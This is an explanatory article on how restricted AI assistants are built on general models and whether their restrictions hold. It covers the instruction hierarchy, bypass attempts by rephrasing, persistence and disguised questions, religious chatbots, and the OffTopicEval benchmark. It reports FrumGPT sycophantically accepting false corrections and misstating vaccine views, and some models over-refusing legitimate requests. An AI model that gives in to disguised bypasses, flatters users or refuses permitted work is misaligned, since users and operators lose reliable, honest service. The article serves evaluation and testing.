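# Restricted AI assistants built on general-purpose models: do their content restrictions hold?

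## How a restricted assistant is made from a general model

A restricted assistant is a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose language model but declines, avoids or reframes some of what that model could write. A scripture-study companion, a talking toy for five-year-olds and a bank's help desk can all run on the same general model, which a developer trained on a very large amount of text for almost any use. Few of the companies behind such products train a model from scratch, because that costs far more than restricting an existing one with a page of instructions. Besides writing instructions, companies may train the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), add separate checks on its inputs and outputs (filters), or combine these methods.

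The developer trains the general model. The operator, such as a toy maker or a bank, configures it for other people to use. The user types or speaks to it. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, occurs when a user's input or series of inputs gets the assistant to produce restricted content.

### One question on its way through

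Suppose a small software company runs a history homework helper for pupils aged 13 to 17 on another firm's model. The company wants the helper to answer history questions (in-domain requests) and to refuse help with making or buying alcohol (out-of-domain requests). A pupil asks, "How did people make gin at home during Prohibition?"

The first check is on the user's account. It uses the login, a stated date of birth, a subscription and perhaps past use, but not what the user asks, such as the question about gin. The operator runs this check and can change it, and the developer does both in its own apps. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. According to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a post on a site about AI safeguards, the company paired them with a classifier that predicts a user's age. Account checks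 can also give users more access. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for cyber defenders whom the company has approved.

The model receives none of this unless somebody passes it on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that in products that use its API, the connection for outside software, the model cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the operator.

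The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a model (often a small one) that has learned from examples to tell acceptable text from unacceptable text. It receives the pupil's message, perhaps with the conversation so far, and returns a score before any answer has been written. Somebody has to choose the score at which a message is blocked, and that choice matters about as much as the classifier does. A crude filter would block the gin question because of the words "make gin at home". The operator may run its own filter while the developer runs another on everything that comes through the API, and either can retune its filter without changing the model.

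If the message passes, the software assembles the text that the model will read. It puts the operator's written instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation and labels each message with its source. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", so the homework company's system prompt is sent as a "developer message", while "system message" means an instruction from OpenAI itself. The pupil typically sees neither, and the homework company may not know what OpenAI has placed above its instructions. The company can rewrite its own instructions at any time and can also submit lines under the assistant's name that the model never wrote.

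The model then produces an answer piece by piece. How it responds to all that text depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers can change them only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer sells one. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025.

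An output filter checks the model's answer, often alongside the question, before the user sees it, so it can block a recipe produced by an innocent-looking request. It has no information about how the reader will use the text, or whether he got the other half of it from a different app yesterday. As with the input filter, either the operator or the developer may control it. For the gin question, the filter should ideally allow an account of bathtub gin as a social phenomenon but block working instructions.

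### Whose instructions win

The pupil can of course type that the rules no longer apply. Developers prepare for this by training an instruction hierarchy into the model: when instructions conflict, the developer's and the operator's outrank the user's. OpenAI publishes its version, and in the edition of October 2025 the levels run, from the top:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, for example. If two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction.
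2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set, and that may differ between products or with the user's age.
3. Developer: the operator's instructions.
4. User: the instructions of the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace. A request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, though nobody mentioned swearing.

Web pages, tool results, quoted passages and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one. If two instructions have equal authority, the later one applies. So the pupil's announcement should not override the operator's ban on alcohol recipes, but users can later lift a ban they imposed on themselves.

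OpenAI has since replaced that edition with one reorganised around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent, which it presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). The division of labour is the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as OpenAI setting boundaries, operators directing their applications within them, and users directing the work subject to both. The blogger thezvi compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Individual rules have changed level, however. For example, the duty to control the side effects of actions was moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The current order of the levels dates only from September 2025, before which the top two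 had equal authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI deliberately gives operators more control than users over a restricted assistant. Within OpenAI's limits, an operator can narrow what the assistant does almost at will, and the user cannot reverse those restrictions. OpenAI defends this by arguing that operators who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That reliance on the market offers little reassurance to a child using an AI toy that someone else chose.

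Models also learn this sort of ranking through training. The operator's words and the user's words reach the model in one stream of text, and no separate mechanism inside the model forces it to put the operator's first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training can lag behind the latest edition, it can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The written ranking therefore doesn't show how often models follow an operator's prompt, which has to be measured.

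### Why the knowledge stays

A general model gains most of its knowledge in the first, long stage of training, when the developer adjusts billions of weights so that the model predicts text well. If the training text included chemistry books, the principles of distillation are stored across the same weights as school science and the history of Prohibition.

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation given the text so far, P(continuation | text), and the prompt changes only that text. Removing the prompt restores the old probabilities. Other text can also push the probabilities back toward their old values while the prompt is still there, if its influence is strong enough.

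Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but usually leaves the forbidden knowledge in place. The training examples are typically forbidden questions paired with polite refusals, and training on them adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse questions of that sort. Nothing in the procedure rewards forgetting, which would also harm permitted answers because they draw on the same material. An unusual wording may not trigger a refusal, and later fine-tuning, even for an unrelated purpose, may weaken the tendency to refuse, so the forbidden content can return without being taught again. Some methods do target the knowledge itself, by leaving material out of the training text or trying to erase it afterwards, but most commercial restricted assistants do not use them.

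### Three tests of a restriction

People usually think of testing restrictions through pressure within a conversation, which the user can apply only by typing. The user can ask questions near the boundary to find out where it lies, rephrase a request, or persist. The length of a conversation can matter even when the user isn't trying to get around the restrictions. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know this has happened. An early remark such as "I'm thirteen" could be lost.

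Reconfiguration means a change by anyone to the system prompt, the underlying model, its weights or its filters, even if the change isn't aimed at the restriction. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. In March 2026 the company retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and conversations that had begun on them continued automatically on newer ones. An operator whose assistant is moved to a new model in this way needs to test it again, even after thorough testing on the old one.

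The third test is a move to another interface, meaning any route by which people reach a model, such as an app, a website, an API or a downloaded copy. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, records that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but left API access unchanged. Anything trained into the weights stays with the model on every interface. Account checks, system prompts and filters mostly belong to a particular service, and another service may have different ones or none. The developer's promises can also differ by interface. OpenAI commits its own consumer products to certain extra principles, such as openness about the rules behind the model's behaviour, but only encourages API operators to adopt them. A downloaded copy comes with only its weights, which its new owner can change.

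Passing one of these tests is little evidence that an assistant would pass the other two. The homework helper might keep to its restrictions all term despite its pupils' attempts to get around them, then fail after a well-meaning employee makes a one-line edit. A pupil might also close it and ask a different chatbot on the same phone.

### Who is pushing, and which errors count

An ordinary curious user tries a few times to get around a restriction, in their own words, and then gives up. A determined expert reads what others have found, writes software to generate attempts, opens new accounts and keeps notes. A restriction can be good enough for a homework app but far too weak for a laboratory that wants to keep weapons knowledge from such an expert, so a success rate means little unless we know who made the attempts.

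The assistant can fail to refuse an out-of-domain request, or it can over-refuse, which means refusing or diverting a request that it should have answered. The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the assistant declines, and it can't be interpreted without knowing what was in the set. An assistant that refuses everything scores 100% on forbidden questions but is useless. In one example from the Spec, which OpenAI reprints, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Writing the plan complies with the Spec, while opening with a list of ethical questions is a diversion that violates it.

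When forbidden requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can refuse more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose the homework helper receives 10,000 questions a day, 100 of them out-of-domain, and its filter blocks 95% of those along with 2% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 95 out-of-domain questions, misses 5, and blocks 198 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of its refusals are mistakes. The operator can loosen the threshold to block fewer legitimate questions, but the filter will then miss more out-of-domain ones.

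### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Small failure rates add up when someone keeps trying. If each attempt at a bypass succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, that chance is 3% for a pupil who tries three times, passes 50% at the 69th attempt, and reaches about 63% at the 100th. A script that runs overnight is almost certain to succeed. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

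Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Repeating a request word for word may add little, since a model that always picks the most likely continuation will give much the same reply each time. Requests also differ in how often they get through. If one forbidden request in ten gets through on 10% of tries and the other nine never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred tries at a request picked at random will succeed at least once only about 10% of the time. The operator may also notice the attempts and close the account.

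However, people learn from failed attempts, which raises their overall chance of success. If the first fifty failures teach an attacker enough to raise the chance of success per attempt, p, from 1% to 3% for the next fifty, the overall chance across all 100 attempts rises from 63% to about 87%. Within a single conversation, it is hard to guess whether earlier refusals make later success more or less likely. Each refusal stays in the model's input, where it might either reinforce the pattern of refusing or help the user find a better wording.

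Calculating the expected number of failures across all users does not require assuming that requests are independent. If one forbidden request in 10,000 gets through on average, a million such requests produce about a hundred failures, even if each user tries only once.

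## Chatbots tuned to religious values

Since 2023, Jewish and Christian developers have used general-purpose models to build assistants that are supposed to answer in keeping with a faith. Failures of this kind of restriction are harder to count than failures of a ban on alcohol recipes. People can mostly agree on whether an answer breaks such a ban, but two members of a faith may disagree about whether an answer is in keeping with it.

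### The Skver ban and Kosher.Chat

On 27 April 2023 the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim, a strictly Orthodox Jewish sect based in New Square, New York, issued a letter forbidding the use of AI in any form, even by telephone. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) confirmed the letter with a rabbi's secretary and reported its main objection, that AI was an "open internet without any filter". Many Hasidic rabbis discourage internet use but make exceptions for people who install software that filters content by the community's moral standards. The court's objection therefore seemed to leave room for a filtered chatbot.

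Moishy Goldstein, a music producer and religious-studies teacher in Brooklyn, built Kosher.Chat within days. He belongs to Chabad, a different Hasidic movement, and had already made another popular chatbot. He told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had sent him the ban on a Saturday night and suggested a kosher version. He said general chatbots may state as fact secular views that contradict the Torah on geology, biology, religion, gender identity and abortion. He intended Kosher.Chat to answer "mundane questions" without opposing Torah values, but not to answer questions about the Torah itself or about halakha, Jewish religious law.

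Goldstein said the bot drew on whatever OpenAI's model had learned in training, plus information he "trained" it with in response to users' feedback. "Trained" could mean fine-tuning or just adding text to the system prompt, but either way the secular geology was still in the model.

The Jerusalem Post asked Kosher.Chat and OpenAI's chatbot some of the same questions. When asked for heroes, OpenAI's chatbot gave 20 names, including Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Mandela, while Kosher.Chat gave Abraham, Moses, King David and Esther. When asked what "queer" means, Kosher.Chat defined the word and added that Judaism does not condone same-sex relationships. It would not discuss whether there are gay Jews in ultra-Orthodox communities. When asked for a poem about pizza, it left out pepperoni, and it might also add a reminder to say grace after meals. The restriction therefore applied even to a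 subject unlikely to appear on a list of forbidden topics.

The one clear boundary that Goldstein had announced was more of a disclaimer than a restriction, and it did not hold. Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, notes that Kosher.Chat disclaimed authoritative halakhic answers and directed users to Chabad websites, yet answered halakhic questions anyway. Users did not have to rephrase or persist. Goldstein doesn't seem to have minded much. According to i24NEWS's *Check out Kosher.Chat, ChatGPT's Jewish-themed competitor*, he said that users could get "some pretty good answers" about the Torah if they took them with a grain of salt.

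A better filter would not have satisfied everyone. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* reports that about a month after the Skver letter, a larger group of rabbis forbade AI chat by telephone, text or computer, even for business, and added that there was "no way of making this permissible". Developers continued despite the ban. Cooper lists Kosher AI, KosherGPT and RavGPT among the later products, and finds it unclear whether any rabbi supervises them or what standard makes them kosher.

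### Several days with FrumGPT

FrumGPT dates from the same early period of ChatGPT and worked by text message. ("Frum" means religiously observant, in the Orthodox sense.) Its developer, a Baltimore marketing consultant named Eli Hochberg, told The Forward (*Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?*) that he wanted a "filtered and clean" ChatGPT, particularly for communities that avoid the internet for religious reasons. The article does not connect the bot with the Skver ban, though the court's prohibitions included a chatbot that people could text.

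Hochberg said he and a partner had added a "secret sauce" of rabbinic texts representing a wide range of viewpoints. When the reporter asked the bot whose writings it consulted, it listed about a dozen modern leaders, all Haredi, or strictly Orthodox. The list is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible list of sources without having any record of them. But the answers the reporter collected over several days fit the narrow list better than they fit Hochberg's description.

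FrumGPT was consistent in its viewpoint. It rejected women rabbis, denied that Christianity was a legitimate religion, credited Conservative Judaism with good intentions at most, and called progressive Orthodoxy a matter of dispute. It said that a married gay man could not receive the honor of being called up to the Torah reading, but a celibate one could. The Forward recognized this as roughly the position of Agudath Israel, the Haredi umbrella organization.

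FrumGPT did much worse on facts. It identified Rabbi Avrohom Union, head of an Orthodox rabbinical council in California, as head of the Union for Reform Judaism, presumably because of his surname. Asked how much matzah a person must eat at Passover, it said the size of an olive, which is the literal meaning of the Hebrew measure, but most authorities require about half a machine-made matzah. It apologized and agreed when the reporter corrected its mistakes, and it also agreed when the reporter's correction was wrong. This is the closest any account of FrumGPT comes to testing it under pressure. It covers only a few exchanges, but an assistant that accepts whatever the user last said is unlikely to keep to religious law for long when a user disputes it.

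The most serious errors concerned COVID-19 vaccines. Asked whether they were safe, FrumGPT described their safety as debated by medical experts and rabbinic authorities, some of whom recommended vaccination while others advised caution. When the reporter asked who the skeptics were, it listed Shmuel Kamenetsky, Chaim Kanievsky and Shlomo Zalman Auerbach. But Kamenetsky had told people to consult their physicians, Kanievsky had encouraged Haredim of all ages to get vaccinated, and Auerbach had died in 1995.

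The religious framing may have contributed to this. "Some authorities permit it, others are cautious" is a sensible way to answer a question about using electric lights on the Sabbath. But the assistant used the same pattern for a vaccine, which presented a medical question as a rabbinic dispute. Answering the follow-up question then required naming cautious authorities. The assistant misled the reader even though it stayed within its restriction.

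Hochberg replied that the bot had trillions of possible outputs, that all GPT models hallucinate (state false things confidently), and that his bot often reminded users to consult a rabbi. That reminder is a decent safeguard for a question about matzah, but the vaccine question called for a doctor, and Kamenetsky had in fact advised consulting one.

FrumGPT's intended users also had few ways to check its answers. Someone whose phone has no internet access can't easily open another chatbot or look up a correction. The phone probably does more to keep them away from unrestricted answers than anything Hochberg put into the model.

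### Why values are harder to specify than topics

A topic ban restricts which questions an assistant may answer. Borderline questions can be hard to judge, but an assistant that refuses them has complied. A values restriction also governs the answers the assistant gives, including what it mentions first, whom it treats as an authority, and how warm or stern it sounds. An assistant could not satisfy a values restriction by refusing everything, and a classifier that sorts questions into allowed and forbidden would not check most of what the restriction covers.

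Authority is probably the hardest part to test. Asked about Zionism, Kosher.Chat cited the Lubavitcher Rebbe, the late leader of its maker's movement, as having supported it for security reasons without viewing it as a religious matter. FrumGPT called modern Israel a manifestation of God's promise to return the Jews to their homeland. Both bots were for Orthodox users, but they disagreed on whether the state has religious meaning, and a tester would have to take a side before marking either answer wrong. The same is true of FrumGPT's answer on women rabbis. The Orthodox Union, one of the largest Orthodox organizations in the United States, gave much the same answer a decade earlier, yet women now serve as clergy in several of its affiliated synagogues.

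Rabbis broadly agree that a chatbot should not issue religious rulings, but this is hard to turn into an instruction. Mann (2026), writing in Torah Tidbits, separates halakhic information from *p'sak*, a ruling. People have always asked knowledgeable friends about settled law, and he expects that a future AI could be trusted with such questions. A new question, or one with conflicting considerations or personal sensitivities, needs a ruling. The same question can need either, depending on who asks it. "May I eat before morning prayers?" is a question of settled law for most people but needs a ruling if the person asking is diabetic, which they may not think to mention.

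Developers have therefore made different choices about whether their assistants should answer questions of halakha, or Jewish law. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, built a library assistant on Anthropic's Claude that finds sources but, according to Sefaria in The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning*, will not answer halakhic questions. Yochai, an AI study partner that draws mostly on texts from Sefaria, does answer them. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Rabbi Zohar Atkins hopes AI can make studying Torah ‘delightful’* gives the example of whether people need to wear socks to synagogue. An essay in J. Weekly describes how a third product, Rebbe.io, gave a ruling, with sources, on whether one may walk past motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath.

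Some values instructions don't name a topic. In March 2026, alongside a lecture, Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, published text for Orthodox users to give a chatbot. In the text, which appears in *Beyond the Hype* (Wiederblank, 2026), he describes the user as someone who believes in the unique status of the human soul and asks the system to maintain a clear gap between man and machine. He also aims to keep the user from relying on the system too much. A model could follow the intent of these instructions or only change its wording. It isn't obvious how an evaluator would score the difference, or whether a phrase like "I'd be happy to help" would violate the instruction to maintain that gap.

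### OHRBIT's closed library

The Orthodox Union tried to avoid some of these problems by restricting its chatbot's sources. The chatbot is part of OHRBIT, a free app released in early 2026 that also recommends religious classes. Jewish Action's *Spotify for Shiurim?*, an article in the Union's own magazine, says the chatbot draws on about 150,000 recorded classes and several thousand religious books from the Union and approved partners. Rabbi Gil Student, who speaks for the project, says the Union programmed it to explain why users should take practical questions to their rabbi. He also says it is the only AI chatbot he knows of that says when it has no source instead of inventing one. The launch announcement, 5 Towns Jewish Times' *The Orthodox Union Launches Revolutionary AI-Powered Torah App*, also mentions mental-health guardrails and protections against misuse but gives little detail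 about either, and all of these claims come from the app's promoter.

The usual way to build a chatbot on a closed library is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the library for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, along with an instruction to answer from them. Arizona State University's *Torah study accessibility* describes a project for the Orthodox Union that used this method, though it does not mention OHRBIT. If OHRBIT works the same way, only instructions and training discourage the model from filling gaps in the library with what it learned elsewhere. The same may be true of Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot that, according to Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*, relies on 27,000 documents connected to the church.

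The Times of Israel's *I Spent a Day Trying to Break the OU’s Torah AI* describes an afternoon in mid-June 2026 that a blogger spent trying to make OHRBIT fail in its expert mode. To test whether it would fabricate, he asked it to summarize a nonexistent responsum, or written legal opinion, in which Rabbi Moshe Feinstein permitted microphones on the Sabbath. Feinstein famously forbade them, and OHRBIT began its reply by correcting the premise.

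That is better than FrumGPT's tendency to agree with false corrections, but it is only one question about one of the better-known rulings of the last century, and the library may not explain the result. General models can now answer many questions about halakha. Green Prophet's *Can AI be your new rabbi?* (2026) reports on HalachaBench, which gave 17 models 60 questions from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination exams. The best model scored about 80 out of 100. A model that scores that well might well correct the microphone question without a library. A harder test of Student's claim would use an obscure ruling that the library does not contain, where the right response is that the chatbot has no source.

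The microphone question barely tests OHRBIT's other main restriction, on practical rulings, but it shows how weak that restriction may be. A reader who asks what Feinstein wrote and learns that he forbade microphones has learned something about what to do on Saturday. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) quotes a talk in which Wiederblank made a related complaint, that the Union tells people not to rely on the app for practical halakha, "though one wonders what purpose there is in putting it out". The Union would answer that it wants to help people learn, especially people with little Jewish education, but they are also the least able to tell when what they have learned amounts to a ruling.

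### The default outlook underneath

The Skver rabbis complained that general chatbots have no filter, while the creator of BibleIt, a free Christian app built on Claude, complained that ChatGPT's answers about the Bible came back "filtered through cultural guardrails". In his press release, he says he needed an elaborate prompt to get a straight answer. He promises that BibleIt "does not soften hard truths" but reports no test of this. Both complaints make sense if general models have an outlook of their own, which a religious product must override in every answer.

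In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far that outlook is from a Christian one. They asked 20 leading models 807 questions, one question and one answer at a time. The questions cover seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 57% call for judgment, and the rest have factual answers. Other language models, each told to act as a Christian expert in one area, graded the answers on accuracy and moral framing. They also gave credit for relevant considerations from other areas, such as stewardship in an answer about money.

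An earlier, pluralistic version of the benchmark was revised to use the same questions and scoring structure, but without telling its judges to apply Christian criteria. Compared with that version, scores under the Christian criteria were about 17 points out of 100 lower across the seven areas, and 31 points lower in faith. If the 17 is a simple average, scores in the other six areas were nearly 15 points lower on average, so the gap extends beyond openly religious questions. Skytland and colleagues call the models' default approach "Procedural Secularism", in which models avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy and well-being first, and use the language of therapy or consensus.

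Their scoring combines areas with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. This limits how much strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but the effect is mild. A model with 80 in six areas and 40 in the seventh would have a geometric mean of 72.5, compared with an ordinary average of 74.3.

The scores fell because the marking scheme changed, while the models' answers stayed the same. Judges with any specific set of commitments would probably mark down answers written for everybody, and a Buddhist or Marxist rubric might produce just as large a drop. Skytland and colleagues themselves ask readers to treat the scores as relative to the chosen framework. But they also attribute the gap to training objectives rather than technical limits, which a comparison of two rubrics can't establish.

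The judges are also a problem, because each one is a general model given written instructions to act as a Christian expert, which is the kind of restricted assistant whose reliability is in question. If the judges can be trusted, then a prompt can get a model to reason from a Christian standpoint, at least for one answer. In that case, the 17-point gap reflects how models answer when nobody asks for a Christian perspective, and much of it may be easy to close.

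All four named authors work at Gloo, which sells AI products to churches and Christian organizations. The company stands to gain if Christians conclude that ordinary chatbots serve them badly.

Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities found a similar gap using a different method, in three studies released in May 2026. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, the researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to various personal and ethical questions, then checked how often models mentioned it. For questions about grief and loss, people expected religion 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for questions about family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics questions, such as whether to lie to a friend.

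This is better evidence than the Gloo benchmark that the default differs from what many users expect, because the standard comes from a survey rather than a rubric. The standard is American, though, and some summaries are more careful than others. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) says that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions, but Axios gives a figure of 45% for such questions. Expecting religious perspectives is also very different from wanting an assistant that speaks from within one faith.

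The consortium's other main finding was that models tended to encourage some religious conversions and discourage others. Axios reports a bias toward Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism, and against Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. A model that nudges people away from atheism is not simply secular. Baylor University reports that the biases were strongest in xAI's Grok, which disfavored Baha'i, and weakest in models from Anthropic and Meta. Because of these biases, a Jehovah's Witness app could have more to override than a Catholic one, even if their operators wrote equally careful prompts.

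Neither project tested the restricted products. No controlled robustness test of FrumGPT or OHRBIT appears to have been published, and the evidence on Kosher.Chat consists of sample answers and its maker's remarks. Evidence is especially lacking on how reconfiguring a bot affects its restrictions. Goldstein kept adding to Kosher.Chat as users sent feedback, so answers that a journalist collected in its first week may be a poor guide to how the bot behaved a few months later.

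A proper test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could put the same questions to a product and to its general model without the religious instructions, and repeat them late in long conversations and after every model update. Several members of the community could then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The graders' disagreements would be worth publishing too, since they limit how accurate any score can be. Tests on that scale exist for assistants restricted to a single subject, where wrong answers are much easier to define.

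## Assistants told to stay on one subject: the OffTopicEval tests

If an operator tells a banking assistant to discuss only banking, any real answer to a question about prehistory is a failure, even a correct one. Failures are therefore easy to identify, and a tester can count them by the thousand. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) counted them for 26 models, 20 of them open-weight. The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026), has the same headline figures.

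### Twenty-one assistants made by prompt

The researchers built 21 assistants, each using only a system prompt. BankHelper covers balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, BookingBot finds hotels, and others schedule medical appointments or help patients prepare for them. The prompts are thorough. BankHelper's lists what the assistant may and may not do, and includes a warning about users who ask it to ignore its rules, a sentence for refusing everything else, and sample answers. If an assistant like this strays off topic, it does so despite explicit instructions.

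GPT-5 wrote 50 in-domain questions for each assistant, and three annotators replaced any that they didn't all consider in-domain. The plain out-of-domain questions were 3,351 short, factual, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge with subjects from anatomy to world religions. Every assistant got the same ones. Another language model then reworded each question for each assistant, so that it looked like part of that assistant's normal work and pushed the assistant to answer. In the researchers' illustration, an appointment scheduler refuses to convert a mixed number into a fraction, then does so when the calculation seems to belong to its paperwork. Including Chinese and Hindi versions, the set contains 211,113 disguised questions.

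A small model screened each question in the plain set against one randomly chosen assistant's prompt rather than all 21, so an assistant for patients may have received a few nutrition or clinical questions that it could reasonably answer. The rewording also made questions harder. Five models were 12 to 14 points less accurate on BankHelper's versions than on the originals. The added difficulty shouldn't affect the refusal rates much, since an assistant should refuse an off-topic question whether or not it knows the answer.

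### What a score of 77.77 hides

Let A be the percentage of in-domain questions that an assistant accepts, P the percentage of plain out-of-domain questions that it refuses, and D the percentage of disguised ones that it refuses. Lei and colleagues average the two refusal rates and then take the harmonic mean of the result and A:

R = (P + D) / 2

Score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays close to the smaller one. An assistant that either refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

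Qwen-3 235B, the largest open-weight model in the test, accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions in English. It refused 99.32% of plain out-of-domain questions and 28.70% of disguised ones, so R, the average of the two refusal rates, is 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77.

That number combines two very different results. Qwen-3 was nearly perfect with users who asked straightforwardly, but it answered 71% of the disguised questions. Mistral 24B, which scored slightly higher at 79.96, refused 76% of the disguised questions but also turned away more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. A hotel chain whose guests have no reason to disguise their questions would be much better off with Qwen-3, despite its lower score.

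The formula also gives disguised questions the same weight as plain ones, which few operators will find realistic. If 1% of off-topic questions were disguised, Qwen-3's average refusal rate would be 98.6% and its score about 98.8. With equal weights, an assistant that answered every disguised question could still score 66.7 if it handled everything else perfectly.

### Which models failed

Lei and colleagues say in their introduction that models on average fail to detect 12.24% of plain out-of-domain questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. These averages cover only three open-weight models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, in English. The 12.24% matches the detailed results, but the 70.72% appears to be a mistake. The three models failed on 95.79%, 71.30% and 81.79% of disguised questions, an average of 82.96%. The published figure is the increase from 12.24% to 82.96% in percentage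 points, not the failure rate.

Closed models generally did better, though not always. The English results for all six closed models and five of the larger open-weight ones are below. All figures except the score are percentages.

| Model | Score | Disguised refused | Plain refused | In-domain accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 95.24 | 95.14 | 99.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 99.19 | 99.90 | 94.76 |
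| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 63.35 | 98.38 | 99.05 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 79.96 | 76.44 | 99.91 | 73.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 37.32 | 98.86 | 96.67 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 77.77 | 28.70 | 99.32 | 99.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 92.68 | 97.62 | 64.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 73.33 | 35.82 | 80.42 | 99.32 |
| Gemma-3 27B (open) | 63.78 | 18.21 | 94.22 | 73.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 77.96 | 7.90 | 99.90 |
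| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 53.93 | 4.21 | 69.73 | 99.62 |

GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised questions, although its score looks respectable. Claude Opus 4.1 did far better, but the researchers got a coding answer from both models by transforming a question further. They withheld the method. A single success shows that a determined user can get past the restriction, but it does not show how often.

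The project's repository, declare-lab's *OffTopicEval* (2025), lists the same closed-model scores. No scores for models released in 2026 appear to have been published, so the table records how 2025's models behaved.

Most open-weight models refused more disguised questions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.70% in English, 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. The researchers wrote the disguises in English and then translated them, so the higher refusal rate in Hindi may reflect less convincing disguises rather than stronger restrictions. Some of the combined scores in these languages are wrong. Lei and colleagues give Gemma-3 27B a score of 22.26 in Chinese, but its acceptance and refusal rates produce a score of about 45. Several other Gemma and Phi scores have the same problem.

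OffTopicEval also concludes that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes assistants easier to fool. This was true of several Qwen-3 models. The 8B model refused 46% of disguised questions with reasoning off and 6% with it on. But the 30B model refused 24% in its ordinary release and 93% in its reasoning release, and the 4B model also improved. Alibaba released the ordinary and reasoning versions of the 30B and 4B models as separate sets of weights, whereas the 8B model is a single set with a reasoning mode. Training may therefore matter more than reasoning. An operator who switched between the two 30B releases would have seen very different refusal rates without changing the system prompt.

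### Changing the prompt

Editing the prompt can affect refusal rates as much as changing the model. Lei and colleagues started with only the first part of each system prompt and added the remaining seven parts one at a time. Judging by the headings in the printed prompts, the fourth part lists forbidden behaviour and the fifth tells the assistant to resist manipulation. Adding the fourth part raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusal of plain off-topic questions from 20% to 33%, and adding the fifth raised it to 73%. The fifth part also raised Mistral 24B's refusal of disguised questions from 31% to 72%.

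Adding text to the prompt sometimes made the results worse. Llama's refusal rate reached 85% with six parts, then fell back to 71% when the researchers added the last two, the sample answers and the summary. Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 91% with the shortest prompt to 72% with the longest. An employee editing the prompt could do more damage by cutting the warning about manipulation as boilerplate than by shortening the list of banned topics, and would have to test the changes to find out.

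The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each user's message. One version, P-ground, tells the model to ignore what it has just read and focus on the system prompt. The other, Q-ground, tells it to restate the user's question in its simplest form before deciding whether to answer, which removes some of the wording that disguises an off-topic question.

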